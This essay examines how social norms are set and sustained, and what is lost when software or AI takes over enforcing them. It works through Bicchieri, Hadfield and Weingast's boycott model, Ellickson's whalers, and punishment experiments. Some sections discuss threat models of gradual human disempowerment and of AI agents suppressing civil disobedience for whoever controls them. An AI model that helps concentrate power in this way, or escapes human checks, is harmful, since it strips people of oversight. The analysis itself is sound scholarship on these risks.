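# Social norms when AI carries out the enforcement

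## Social norms, sanctions and the worry about automated enforcement

A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Examples include waiting one's turn in a queue, returning a favour and keeping one's voice down in a library. Other people enforce these rules, without legislation or police, by noticing a breach, judging it and responding with a sanction. A sanction is any response that leaves the rule-breaker worse off, from a frown or a bad rating to dismissal or exclusion.

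Software now does some of this work. Platforms use it to find and remove posts, delivery and ride-hailing apps turn customers' ratings into scores that affect a driver's work, and employers use it to monitor staff. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), content moderation algorithms define acceptable behaviour online, users adapt to them, and feedback and regulation in turn change the algorithms. People also ask AI assistants for personal guidance. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes people consulting AI systems before, alongside or instead of their peers, but calls the evidence for actual delegation uneven.

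When people enforce norms, they keep order, and they may also keep the norms roughly in line with what the people living under them need. The worry is that an automated enforcer could keep order more reliably and with less effort but lose this second function.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), builds her definition out of expectations and preferences. Take a rule for situations where people's interests partly conflict but all could gain by cooperating. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

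- They know that the rule exists and applies to that kind of situation.
- They prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people need nothing more. Others must also believe that a breach might bring a sanction.

"Enough" is deliberately vague because people have different thresholds. A norm can also exist without anyone following it, if people know the rule and would follow it if they expected others to, but do not expect them to.

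The conditional preference separates a norm from a shared habit. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but they would still wear them if their neighbours stopped. A convention, such as driving on the right, depends on what others do, but interests coincide, so nobody is tempted to drive on the left once everyone else drives on the right. Following a social norm, however, means passing up a gain. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains that laws differ from social norms in form. The state formally establishes a law and specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is. Social norms are often unspoken, nobody can say when they began, and they are enforced through informal sanctions like gossip, ridicule and ostracism.

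The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how a norm changes a choice. Its numbers also fit two passengers in the quiet carriage of a train, who can each stay quiet or make loud phone calls. If both stay quiet, each gets 3. If only one calls, the caller gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both call, each gets 1. Calling gives a passenger one point more whatever the other does, so two self-interested passengers both call and get 1 each.

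Passengers who follow a norm of quiet rank the outcomes differently. Their first choice is for both to stay quiet, followed by both calling, then calling while the neighbour stays quiet, and finally being the only quiet one. The best reply is now to match the neighbour, so each passenger's choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

A fine works differently. If a call is certain to bring a fine worth more than one point, a passenger does better by staying quiet whatever the neighbour does, so beliefs about the neighbour no longer matter. Bicchieri makes the general objection that theories explaining norms by costs and benefits alone describe a person who calculates penalties and for whom other people's conduct is irrelevant. A carriage can therefore be silent without having a social norm. Another can have both a norm and fines, and an observer could not tell the two carriages apart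 until the fines were removed.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, defines norms through sanctions instead. A behaviour is normative, on this paper's definition, when a society-wide pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it, and people reproduce that pattern because of precedent. The sanction need not reach the offender. Someone who tells friends that a president behaved appallingly changes the friends' idea of how presidents should behave. Bicchieri, by contrast, allows for norms that nobody enforces, which survive because enough people find each other's expectations reasonable. If norms require a pattern of sanctioning, as Leibo and colleagues hold, whoever takes over the sanctioning gains influence over the norm itself.

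### Enforcement in six steps

"Enforcement" covers six jobs, and a machine can take over only some of them. The quiet carriage example illustrates all six, beginning with the case where passengers have only each other to rely on.

1. Setting the rule. The operator's sign asks for quiet, but passengers settle what that means. Murmured conversation passes and a phone call at full volume does not.
2. Noticing a breach. Whoever sits within earshot notices. A call in an empty carriage disturbs nobody, and nobody learns of it.
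3. Judging it. Neighbours take in the volume, the length and the likely reason. A woman who has just heard of a death in the family gets more latitude than a man closing a sale.
4. Sanctioning. Someone sighs, stares or points at the sign. Speaking up takes some nerve, because the caller may turn nasty, and many passengers wait for somebody else to do it.
5. Hearing objections. The caller can explain on the spot, and the neighbours can relent.
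6. Revising the rule. Nobody decides this. When the train stands outside a station for an hour, everyone phones home and no one minds. If passengers stop reacting to short calls on ordinary evenings as well, short calls become acceptable.

If the operator fits microphones above the seats and automatically charges fines to the card that paid for the ticket, somebody at the operator or its supplier has to turn the rule into a number, say 60 decibels for more than ten seconds. The system then detects nearly every breach, including the call in the empty carriage, but judging is reduced to comparing the sound with the threshold. A coughing fit may produce a false positive, a sanction on an innocent act. A long, maddening call at 58 decibels may produce a false negative, a breach that goes unsanctioned.

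Passengers no longer need the nerve to sanction a caller themselves. This helps timid passengers, who used to put up with the noise, and perhaps also the kinds of callers whom other passengers are quicker to scold. But if the fine arrives on the caller's phone without anyone else in the carriage knowing, it lacks the effect on onlookers that Leibo and colleagues treat as central. A fined caller who objects fills in a web form, which goes to staff who did not hear the call. Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent a seller who knew of the defect. By the same reasoning, a wrongly fined passenger has a grievance against the railway but not against the other passengers, who took no part.

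The sixth step changes most, because the operator now decides when the threshold moves and may care about complaints, running costs or the income from fines. Passengers who find the rule silly can write to the company, but they can no longer relax it by letting a call go unchallenged. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast have built a model of social order around this ability to withhold enforcement.

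All of this is avoidable. A sensor that only lit a small lamp above the seat would automatically detect a possible violation but leave passengers to judge it, argue about it and impose any sanction.

### The argument about culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of the worry. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden takeover by AI, a process they call gradual disempowerment. On their account, two kinds of tie have kept these systems serving people. Some are explicit, like voting and consumer choice. Others are implicit and exist because the systems could not run without human participation. An employer needs workers, and a state needs officials, who use their discretion when they apply the law to everyone else.

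Even more basically, culture has depended on human minds to hold beliefs, customs and stories, and on people to pass them on. A custom that ruined its carriers tended to lose them, so the customs that lasted were at least roughly compatible with human welfare. AI systems can now take over human thinking in every cultural role, whether creating culture, spreading it or selecting what to keep. A practice that spreads through machines can therefore survive even if the people who follow it do badly, or if no people follow it.

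Kulveit and colleagues list content moderation among the ways people steer culture, but they do not work out the case of norm enforcement. Extending their argument to it requires four further claims: that enforcement by people has kept norms closer to people's interests than they would otherwise have been; that the work of enforcing, rather than something else such as elections, produced this effect; that machines can enforce norms without people doing that work; and that nothing else takes the place of that work. The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This common objection matters less here, because a noise sensor with a billing system needs no further progress.

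The claim about the past is the most open to objection. A harmful custom can disappear because the communities that follow it collapse, but this kind of selection is slow and coarse. It could never have shaped a rule about phone calls, since no community has collapsed over one. If human enforcement keeps everyday norms in line with people's interests, it must do so through a finer mechanism that works while the community is healthy.

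There is also plenty of evidence that human enforcement keeps bad norms going. Bicchieri writes that many norms are not socially beneficial and are hard to remove once established. Her account explains how a norm can last even though most people dislike it. Suppose most women in a community would rather not wear a veil, but each sees the others wearing one and takes this as a sign of conviction. Each then believes the others expect it of her and complies, which misleads the others in turn. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that gossip, informal monitoring and concern for reputation can lead people to censor themselves or avoid beneficial departures from a norm.

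The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises this kind of doubt about Kulveit and colleagues' framework. The framework assumes a society already aligned well enough for its corrective feedback to work, and if they have misjudged that starting point, the conclusions that depend on it would need re-examining. The objection has force, but it does not refute their argument, which requires only that norms serve people better when people enforce them than when a system with no stake in the result does. That may be true even if norms enforced by people serve them badly.

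### Drift that hides itself

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argues that people may never notice norms drifting away from their interests. People do notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But they judge culture by preferences that culture itself formed, so a drift that also changes those preferences looks to them like a change in what they want. Sahoo defines memetic capture as the process in which AI agents progressively displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until cultural evolution no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise the displacement. Sahoo wants safeguards in place before deployment because consumer boycotts, public consultations and elections all rely on people recognising a loss.

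After fifteen years of sensors in the quiet carriage, passengers might come to think it rude to ask a stranger to be quiet, and to see that as the machine's job anyway. A survey might then find them content with the fines. Their contentment would be sincere, but the sensors would have helped to produce it, so it would be poor evidence that the arrangement suits them.

The difficulty is that changed preferences are not in themselves a sign of capture. Bicchieri cites smoking and sexual mores as norms that changed fast, and many people who have changed their minds about smoking would say that they now see the matter better. An argument on which contentment and complaint both fit the theory cannot be tested by asking people how they feel. Sahoo's answer is to measure participation instead. One of the proposed indices takes the share of curation decisions in each channel that people make with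 real power to override the software, and weights it by the channel's reach:

$$\pi_s = \frac{\sum_c r_c H_c}{\sum_c r_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the reach of channel $c$ and $H_c$ is the share of its decisions under human oversight. If a platform with nine million users has people overseeing a tenth of its decisions, and a forum with one million has them overseeing all, the index is (9 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / 10, or 0.19. The index is usable, but it measures who decides, not whether the decisions benefit anyone. The unwanted veil would score 1, the maximum. Sahoo's direct evidence is also thin. It consists mainly of two examples that are not cases of norm enforcement, the history of recommendation algorithms and "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and that, according to the paper, later appeared in other companies' models.

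Participation in enforcement can therefore fail to track people's interests, and the case against automated enforcement depends on how closely it does track them. The first question is whether people enforce a rule less when it hurts them and punish mostly those who did wrong. If they do, the reason might be the burden that enforcers bear, what onlookers learn from seeing someone bear it, or the small tolerated breaches through which a rule changes. The next question is what remains of each when a machine does the noticing, judging or sanctioning. If Sahoo is even partly right, surveys of satisfaction cannot settle these questions on their own. Better evidence would come from places where people and machines enforce the same rule side by side, or where one replaced the other, with records of both.

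## How ordinary people's power to withhold sanctions shapes norms

Enforcing a norm burdens the enforcer, so people whom the norm serves badly have a reason not to enforce it. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) modeled how this reluctance limits what the norm can be. In their model, a community without police can keep law-like rules in force as long as the rules serve the people doing the punishing well enough.

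### A seller and two buyers

In the model, two buyers, A and B, buy from the same seller every round and pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can save money on one buyer's order at that buyer's expense, for example by switching to a slower carrier. No court can punish the seller. The buyers can only boycott, which means buying nothing in the next round.

A numerical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to a buyer, the price is 60, and supplying them properly costs the seller 30. A seller who cheats saves the 30, and the buyer gets nothing of value. In every round, each buyer has a one-in-ten chance of being cheated. Everyone values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now.

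If one buyer boycotts, the seller loses a profit of 30 in the next round, which is worth 27 now. Cheating saves the seller 30, so a lone boycott does not deter it. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth 54 now, and cheating no longer pays. But boycotters also lose money, because buying even from a seller who cheats at every opportunity brings an average profit of 30 a round (a 90% chance of goods worth 100, minus the price).

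The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating. A manufacturer that keeps no stock and needs parts on the day they are due will treat a two-day delay as a breach, while one with a full warehouse may not care. Hadfield and Weingast assume that outsiders cannot work out a buyer's private standard without unreasonable effort or expense. B therefore cannot tell which deliveries to A deserve a boycott, and the seller cannot tell which ones to avoid.

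They all need a third party that publicly sorts deliveries into wrongful and acceptable ones, which Hadfield and Weingast came to call a classification institution. A court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village can do this without any power to punish. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that builds on the model adds that the institution can be entirely implicit. People then learn the shared classification by watching what others punish. In that form the model covers social norms as well as law.

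### The participation constraint

A buyer will join a boycott only if the public classification agrees with the buyer's own judgement often enough. Take all the deliveries that would wrong a buyer in that buyer's own eyes, and let $r$ be the share of them that the institution would also condemn. For a buyer who expects the other to boycott too, the condition in *What is Law?* is:

$$r \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left[\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}-\frac{P}{\theta V}\right]$$

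Here $\delta$ is the weight on the next round (0.9 in the example), $\theta$ is the risk of being cheated (0.1), $P$ is the price (60) and $V$ is the value of the goods (100). This is a participation constraint, the condition a norm must meet for ordinary people to accept the burden of enforcing it.

With these numbers $r$ must be at least one third, and simple accounting gives the same answer. A boycott costs the buyer 30 now. Ending all cheating would save the buyer an average of 10 a round indefinitely, starting next round, which is worth 90 now. A rule that covers a share $r$ of the buyer's grievances is therefore worth $90r$, which reaches 30 when $r$ is one third.

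Buyer A loses more by going first, because A has to boycott alone for one round to propose a rule and then boycott again together with B. A loses 57 over the two boycotts and protection starts a round later, so A needs an $r$ of at least 0.70 even if B is certain to follow.

Now suppose A proposes a rule that condemns nine tenths of what A objects to but only two tenths of what B objects to. B would gain 18 from the rule but lose 30 by boycotting, so B keeps buying. A's boycott alone does not deter the seller, who goes on cheating both of them. To get B's help, A has to include more of B's objections in the rule. A rule that condemns eight tenths of what A objects to and four tenths of what B objects to is worth about 65 to A and 36 to B. Both would now gain more from the rule than they lose by boycotting, so both boycott and the cheating stops.

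Once the arrangement is running, a mistake by the seller may oblige B to boycott over a wrong done to A. B loses 30 by boycotting, and the boycott does not undo the harm to A. B boycotts anyway, because the seller and A would take a failure to do so as a sign that the rule no longer suited B. They would then stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller would go back to cheating B as well.

The formula also shows how little protection the constraint can give. B accepts a rule that serves A twice as well. If the buyers care more about the future and give the next round a weight of 0.99, B will enforce a rule that covers only 3% of B's grievances. Greater risk also lowers the minimum a buyer will accept, from a third to a ninth when the chance of being cheated doubles to one in five. The seller, whom the rule binds, has no say in it. The model even excludes false positives by assuming that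 a buyer who is content with a delivery never gets the other buyer to boycott over it.

### Why enforcers want clear, general and open rules

Legal philosophers have long said that good law should be clear, general, stable and neutral, among other qualities. They usually justify these qualities by what citizens need in order to obey the law, or by moral limits on state power. Hadfield and Weingast derive much the same list by considering what ordinary people need in order to punish violations voluntarily.

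Joint punishment depends on clear rules. If A reads the rule as condemning a delivery and B does not, A boycotts alone and wastes the money. A also cannot tell whether B misread the rule or has given up on it. A community that relies on joint punishment therefore needs someone to give a single answer in doubtful cases, which would explain why developed legal systems tend to have one supreme court.

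The seller only needs to know the rules for the current round, even if they change in the next. The buyers need the rules to last because they make a sacrifice now for protection over many later rounds, so a rule that might soon change is worth little to them.

Generality and openness follow from the private standards. Neither the institution nor A knows B's business, so an abstract rule is more likely to cover B's needs than a list of A's past complaints. B will also trust an institution more if it listens when a case comes up, because the manufacturer without stock can then explain why two days matter. B has good reason to reject an institution with a stake in the outcome, so A cannot offer A's own opinion as the rule.

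The proof shows that a clear and stable rule can sustain boycotts, but not that every rule with willing enforcers must be clear and stable. The points about openness and abstract wording are conjectures, because the model does not include how a community picks its institution.

### Ranchers and whalers

Evidence that enforcers shape rules to suit themselves comes mainly from the law professor Robert Ellickson. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), he proposed that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make their members as well off as possible in total. He called a group close-knit if its members had continuing relationships that gave each of them enough power and information to sanction the others. He defined a good norm as one that keeps down both the resources spent settling disputes and the gains people miss by failing to cooperate.

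His best-known case is in *Order Without Law* (1991), a study of stray cattle in Shasta County in northern California. He went there to test the Coase theorem, the economic claim that neighbours who can bargain will reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law holds liable. The Shasta County neighbours did cooperate, but they did not start from their legal rights. *Beastly Neighbors*, Yngvesson's 1993 review of the book, reports that residents held livestock owners responsible for what their animals did, and that this norm overrode formal entitlements. Neighbours informally agreed how to share the cost of fences, and they gossiped about those who did not repay what they owed.

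The 1989 paper is about whaling between roughly 1750 and 1870, when a single whale could be worth several years of an average family's income. Crews often disputed a whale that one had harpooned and another had killed. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and docile. They followed an easily applied rule that a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected the two. Sperm whales are fast, dive deep and swim in schools, so the line might break or the crew might have to cut it. American whalers who hunted them tended to follow a different rule, under which the crew that harpooned a whale first had a claim to it as long as they kept chasing it. This rule was harder to apply, but it rewarded the most difficult part of the hunt. As far as Ellickson could establish, no government or trade association issued either rule.

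Ellickson set limits on the hypothesis. It covers the "ordinary run of problems" and not the foundations of a society. It is also better at ruling norms out than at predicting them. No whaling fleet, for instance, let a ship simply pull away a whale that another had caught, but nobody could have used the theory to predict which of the sensible rules a fleet would adopt. He also admitted that explanations after the fact risk being too neat.

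The whalers' norms also did nothing to stop them from destroying the whale stocks they depended on. A quota would have required biological knowledge and worldwide monitoring, which informal sanctions could not provide. New Englanders may have gained by taking the whales before crews from elsewhere could. Ellickson concluded that a norm that enriches a group can harm outsiders more than it benefits the group.

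American whalers hardly ever went to court over a whale until the 1850s, when their industry was beginning to decline. Ellickson suggested that some captains, seeing that their working relationships would soon end, no longer had much reason to respect the norms. This fits the participation constraint well, because in the formula people who put less weight on future rounds demand more from a rule before they will enforce it.

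Both cases have critics. Deal (2011) argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, settled disputes case by case, without universal norms. In Deal's account, a court misunderstood them, and scholars then took its ruling as proof of a fixed rule. If so, this close-knit group still kept the peace, but some of the evidence about what their norms were is unreliable.

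Yngvesson's more relevant objection is that she doubts Shasta County was close-knit in the sense the theory needs. The ranching families had been there for generations and had ties to local officials. The owners of small plots, many of them retirees from the cities, had few allies and little influence over how ranchers controlled their cattle. She finds lawsuits, petitions and feuds in the book's own material, alongside the friendly phone calls. A norm that emerges from such a contest may favour the stronger side, even if everyone calls it good neighbourliness.

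### Harmful norms that people enforce on each other

Other research shows how people can enforce norms that serve hardly anyone. In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a population whose members follow a rule, punish those who break it and also punish those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, this strategy is stable, because anyone who stops following it does worse. This holds whatever the rule requires, whether that is sharing food or taking part in a ritual that injures everyone.

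Shunning people who refuse to enforce a rule makes the participation constraint easier to meet. B refused to enforce the lopsided rule because B would lose 30 by enforcing it and gain only 18. If other people would shun B for refusing, and B would lose more than 12 from being shunned, B will enforce the rule after all. If B would lose more than 30, B will enforce even a rule that is worth nothing to B.

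Hadfield and Weingast excluded strategies that punish people for not punishing others. They found it hard to explain why anyone would adopt such strategies, and they reasoned that buyers with different private standards would not agree on when punishment was due. The second reason is much weaker once a shared classification exists, because refusing to punish can itself be classified as wrong. For example, a religious community that shuns a former member may also shun relatives who keep talking to that person. So the power to withhold sanctions protects people only where they can use it without being sanctioned themselves.

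Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in experiments published in 2008 that people sometimes punish those who cooperate. Participants in 16 pools in cities around the world played the same game, in which groups of four could put money into a common fund that benefited every member. After each round, each player could pay to reduce another's earnings. In some pools players punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, which is called antisocial punishment. In some of these pools, it cancelled the benefit that punishment otherwise brought to cooperation.

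Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The result contradicts the idea that people left free to punish will mostly target those who harm the group. It is consistent with the model, because the players had no shared classification of what deserved punishment and each acted on a private view.

People also enforce norms that they privately reject. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in 2009 with a wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had gone along with a majority opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the lone dissenter. They propose that conformists criticise dissenters in order to look sincere. In a further study, observers took such criticism as a sign of real conviction.

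In the boycott model, a buyer who punishes a violation reveals that the rule still suits that buyer. Willer and colleagues show that people can fake this signal by enforcing norms they privately doubt. Each false enforcer makes the norm look more widely supported, which puts more pressure on the next doubter. An unwanted norm can then persist because people mistake enforcement for support, much as the unwanted veil persists in Bicchieri's account because people mistake compliance for support.

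Footbinding in China combined several of these mechanisms. For about a thousand years, families broke and bound the feet of young girls, and mothers were usually responsible for it. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie attributes the practice's persistence to the marriage market. Parents believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, which was true as long as other parents believed it too. A family that disliked the practice could not give it up alone without hurting its daughter's chances of marrying well.

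Reformers in the late nineteenth century set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave girls with natural feet a group of families they could marry into. In one rural district, Tinghsien, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

### Whose refusal counts

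Someone who values enforcement by people can accept all of this evidence and make a smaller claim. Because a norm needs willing enforcers, they can veto it, which limits how badly it can treat them but does not make it a good norm. The end of footbinding supports this reading, since the practice collapsed once enough families together stopped penalising natural feet. But footbinding had crippled girls for centuries before families used this veto, which became effective only when they could see that enough others would refuse too.

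The veto also belongs only to people whose help the enforcers need. Hadfield and Weingast illustrate this by adding a third buyer, C, to their market. The rule has to cover C's interests only if A and B can't deter the seller without C joining the boycott. They suggest imagining A and B as members of an elite and C as a peasant. If the elite could deter the seller alone, a rule that condemned only wrongs against the elite would be stable.

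The same pattern appears in the real cases. Shasta County's newcomers had less to withhold than its ranchers did. The girls whose feet were bound had nothing to withhold, and the families who ended the practice did so on their behalf. Where power is unequal, then, enforcement by people ties a norm to the interests of those who can make trouble by refusing to enforce it. This tie is weaker than Ellickson's hypothesis suggests, and nobody in this literature has measured its strength across ordinary norms. It still gives those who design a rule some reason to consider what other people will put up with.

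### When enforcement no longer needs volunteers

Suppose A, B and the seller now trade on an online marketplace, and its software deducts 35 from the seller's account for every delivery it classifies as wrongful. Cheating saves only 30, so the seller stops cheating. Nobody has to boycott, so the participation constraint no longer applies. The software can enforce the lopsided rule that B refused to support, or a rule that matches neither buyer's grievances and protects only the marketplace's revenue. B may still dislike the lopsided rule, but the seller's behaviour no longer depends on what B does.

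This is an inference from Hadfield and Weingast's model. They applied the same reasoning to governments in *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?* (2016). They argued that a state that enforces every rule itself, and so no longer has to recruit and coordinate volunteers, will not reliably keep its rules general, neutral and stable. It may do so, but its structure does not require it to.

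The legal scholar Lisa Austin applied the argument to technology in a 2016 review of that paper for Jotwell. She observed that police increasingly get information from telephone and internet companies, so they depend less on individuals choosing to come forward with what they know. If needing that cooperation helps keep a state within the law, bypassing it may weaken the restraint. Austin raised this as a question for further work, and she was writing about data held by companies, not about AI that judges or punishes.

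The inference applies only where a machine takes over the sanction. Software that only announced which deliveries were wrongful would be another classification institution. Like the warning lamp in the quiet carriage, it would leave the sanction to people. It might even help A and B coordinate if its answers were clear and consistent. When the machine also imposes the penalty, someone must still decide what it penalises, and Leibo and colleagues consider a robust governance structure for that decision a minimum requirement.

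Dropping the constraint can also help people such as buyer C, whom A and B had no reason to protect. C could get the same protection as they do, because the software does not need A and B to care. Software also does not criticise dissenters to look sincere, and nobody has to threaten it with shunning to make it act. Whether C benefits depends on who writes the rule and what they want, and the model does not predict this once the enforcers' consent no longer matters.

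A state that punishes centrally still needs people to do the work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, formal enforcement fails if the police will not arrest, prosecutors will not prosecute and judges will not rule. Automation can also remove the need for their cooperation. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that automated policing reduces the number of officers a commander has to win over, in the extreme case to none.

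Tokson's example of what would be lost is from South Korea in 2024, when the president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. When one soldier pointed his rifle at a party spokeswoman, she asked whether he wasn't ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Tokson does not use Hadfield and Weingast's model and writes about armed force, not everyday norms, but his argument has the same structure, in that a ruler who needs many people's cooperation is limited by what they are willing to do.

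People who can no longer leave a rule unenforced can still resist it by protesting, leaving a platform or voting. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers who automate control face a dilemma over when to act. A low threshold punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. According to the paper, China has swung between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. Public anger can therefore constrain enforcers even when they don't need the public's help to punish people.

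Ordinary people's power to withhold sanctions may be a weaker constraint when AI carries out the enforcement. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that protest may become less effective as a state depends less on human cooperation and gets better at predicting and pre-empting resistance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that if AI agents detected and penalised even the smallest offences, they could suppress civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform, and give unprecedented power to whoever controlled them.

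Automation also shifts the effort from people who want to punish a breach to people who would excuse it. People can withhold their own sanctions by doing nothing, but they have to act to oppose an automatic one, and many who would have let a breach pass will not make that effort.

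## What it communicates when a person pays to punish

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who joins a boycott reveals information to others. Similarly, a passenger who asks a caller to stop shows the other passengers that at least one person minds the call enough to risk an argument. They may not learn that from a fine that software charges without anyone's effort.

### Deterrence, condemnation and signalling

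Punishment can deter, because people avoid acts that leave them worse off. It can also express condemnation, so that the offender and everyone watching learn that others think the act was wrong. And it can signal something about the punisher, such as a willingness to stand up for the rule.

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets. Both leave people worse off, but a punishment also conventionally expresses resentment and disapproval. A driver can pay a parking ticket without anyone thinking less of him, whereas a prison sentence usually brings disgrace. Feinberg was writing mainly about the state, and his account does not require punishers to make a sacrifice. A salaried judge can still condemn a thief on the public's behalf. So if a machine's fines fail to condemn, it is probably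 because people don't see anyone's disapproval behind them, and not simply because the machine sacrifices nothing.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from a laboratory game about sharing. In the version that Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, four players each receive 100 tokens and decide how many to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each put in.

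If everyone contributes everything, the account grows from 400 to 600 tokens and each player gets 150. If one player keeps their 100 tokens, the account grows from 300 to 450. Each player then receives 112.5, and the free rider ends up with 212.5. A contributed token returns only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so a self-interested player gives nothing. If all four reason this way, each finishes with the original 100.

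Many experiments add a stage in which players can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Suppose one token spent on punishment takes three from its target. A player earns 62.5 tokens more by free riding than by contributing, and the other three players can cancel that gain by spending 7 tokens each, which takes away 63. The group loses 84 tokens in that round, 21 from the punishers and 63 from the free rider. Since a full contribution adds 50 tokens to the group's total, the group recovers this loss only if the punishment leads the free rider to make at least two extra full contributions. Punishment can therefore raise contributions and still leave everyone poorer.

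A selfish player in a lasting group might also punish a free rider, hoping to gain from that person's later contributions. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ruled out that motive in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by regrouping 240 students after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Even so, 84% paid to punish someone at least once. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was allowed and fell when it wasn't. The students also reported that free riding would make them angry.

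### When punishment leaves a group better off

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such results depend on the details of the game. Its 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions across 360 versions of the game. The versions came in pairs that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. Across the pairs, 13 other features varied, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the price of punishing and whether players could chat.

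On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. It also lowered efficiency by 11%, from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. In a second wave of new versions, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Outcomes varied widely around these averages. Punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster of similar versions, a loss of 44%, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in another, a gain of 43%. These extremes are rough estimates because the researchers had run each of those versions only once. In the second wave they ran each version 8 to 12 times, and the effects still ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

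The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could talk to each other. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to forecast the second, where it explained about half of the variation. None of the 553 people who attempted the same forecasts, including 53 academics, did better. When they scrambled the model's information about chat, its error grew by 60%, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat.

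The researchers suggest that players used the chat to agree on what they expected of each other and to coordinate their punishments, but did not test this. The explanation would fit Hadfield and Weingast's claim that people who punish need a shared classification of what deserves punishment.

The price of punishing made almost no difference to the forecasts. This counts against the idea that punishment works better when the punisher sacrifices more. However, the price ranged from one to four coins, so the experiment did not test free punishment, which is the case that matters most for machines.

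### Disapproval that costs nothing

In a public goods experiment published in 2003, David Masclet, Charles Noussair, Steven Tucker and Marie-Claire Villeval let players send each other disapproval points after seeing what the others had contributed. The points cost nothing to send and took nothing from the recipient. At first, they raised contributions about as much as monetary punishment did, but their effect then weakened while that of monetary punishment lasted. People evidently respond to condemnation itself, but they may stop once they see that it has no consequences.

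In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues found that combining material punishment with a statement of the norm produced higher and more stable cooperation than either did alone, and at a lower cost to the group.

The effect of disapproval depends on who expresses it. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, showed 122 students in China a message sent to a player, calling them selfish for giving away only 20 of 100 points. Half the students read that the message came from the person who had received the 20 points, and half that it came from an uninvolved third party. The students then divided 100 points themselves, anonymously and with no risk of punishment. Those who thought a third party had written the message gave away 37 points on average, compared with 31 in the other group. They also expected other students to be more generous, and this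 expectation accounted for much of the difference in giving. Their beliefs about what others would approve of changed too but did not predict what they gave.

The words were identical, so the students must have responded to what they inferred from the writer's position. A victim may just want revenge, while a bystander's objection suggests how people in general see the matter. An automated fine also comes from an uninvolved party, but it may not reveal anything about other people's views or habits.

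### What punishers show about themselves

A sacrifice is informative if it is easier for some kinds of people than for others. Suppose that onlookers prefer trustworthy partners and that being chosen as a partner is worth 5. Apart from that benefit, punishing a cheat leaves a trustworthy person 3 worse off and an opportunist 8 worse off, because the trustworthy person has more to gain from a cooperative community. Only the trustworthy person will then punish, so onlookers can infer that someone who punishes is trustworthy. If punishing left neither of them worse off, both would do it and onlookers would learn nothing.

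Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand developed this idea in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (2016). In their experiments, a bystander could pay to punish a player who had refused to share. An observer who knew the bystander's choice then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. Observers entrusted more to bystanders who had punished, and those bystanders did return more of it. But when bystanders could also help someone directly, observers gave much less weight to whether they had punished.

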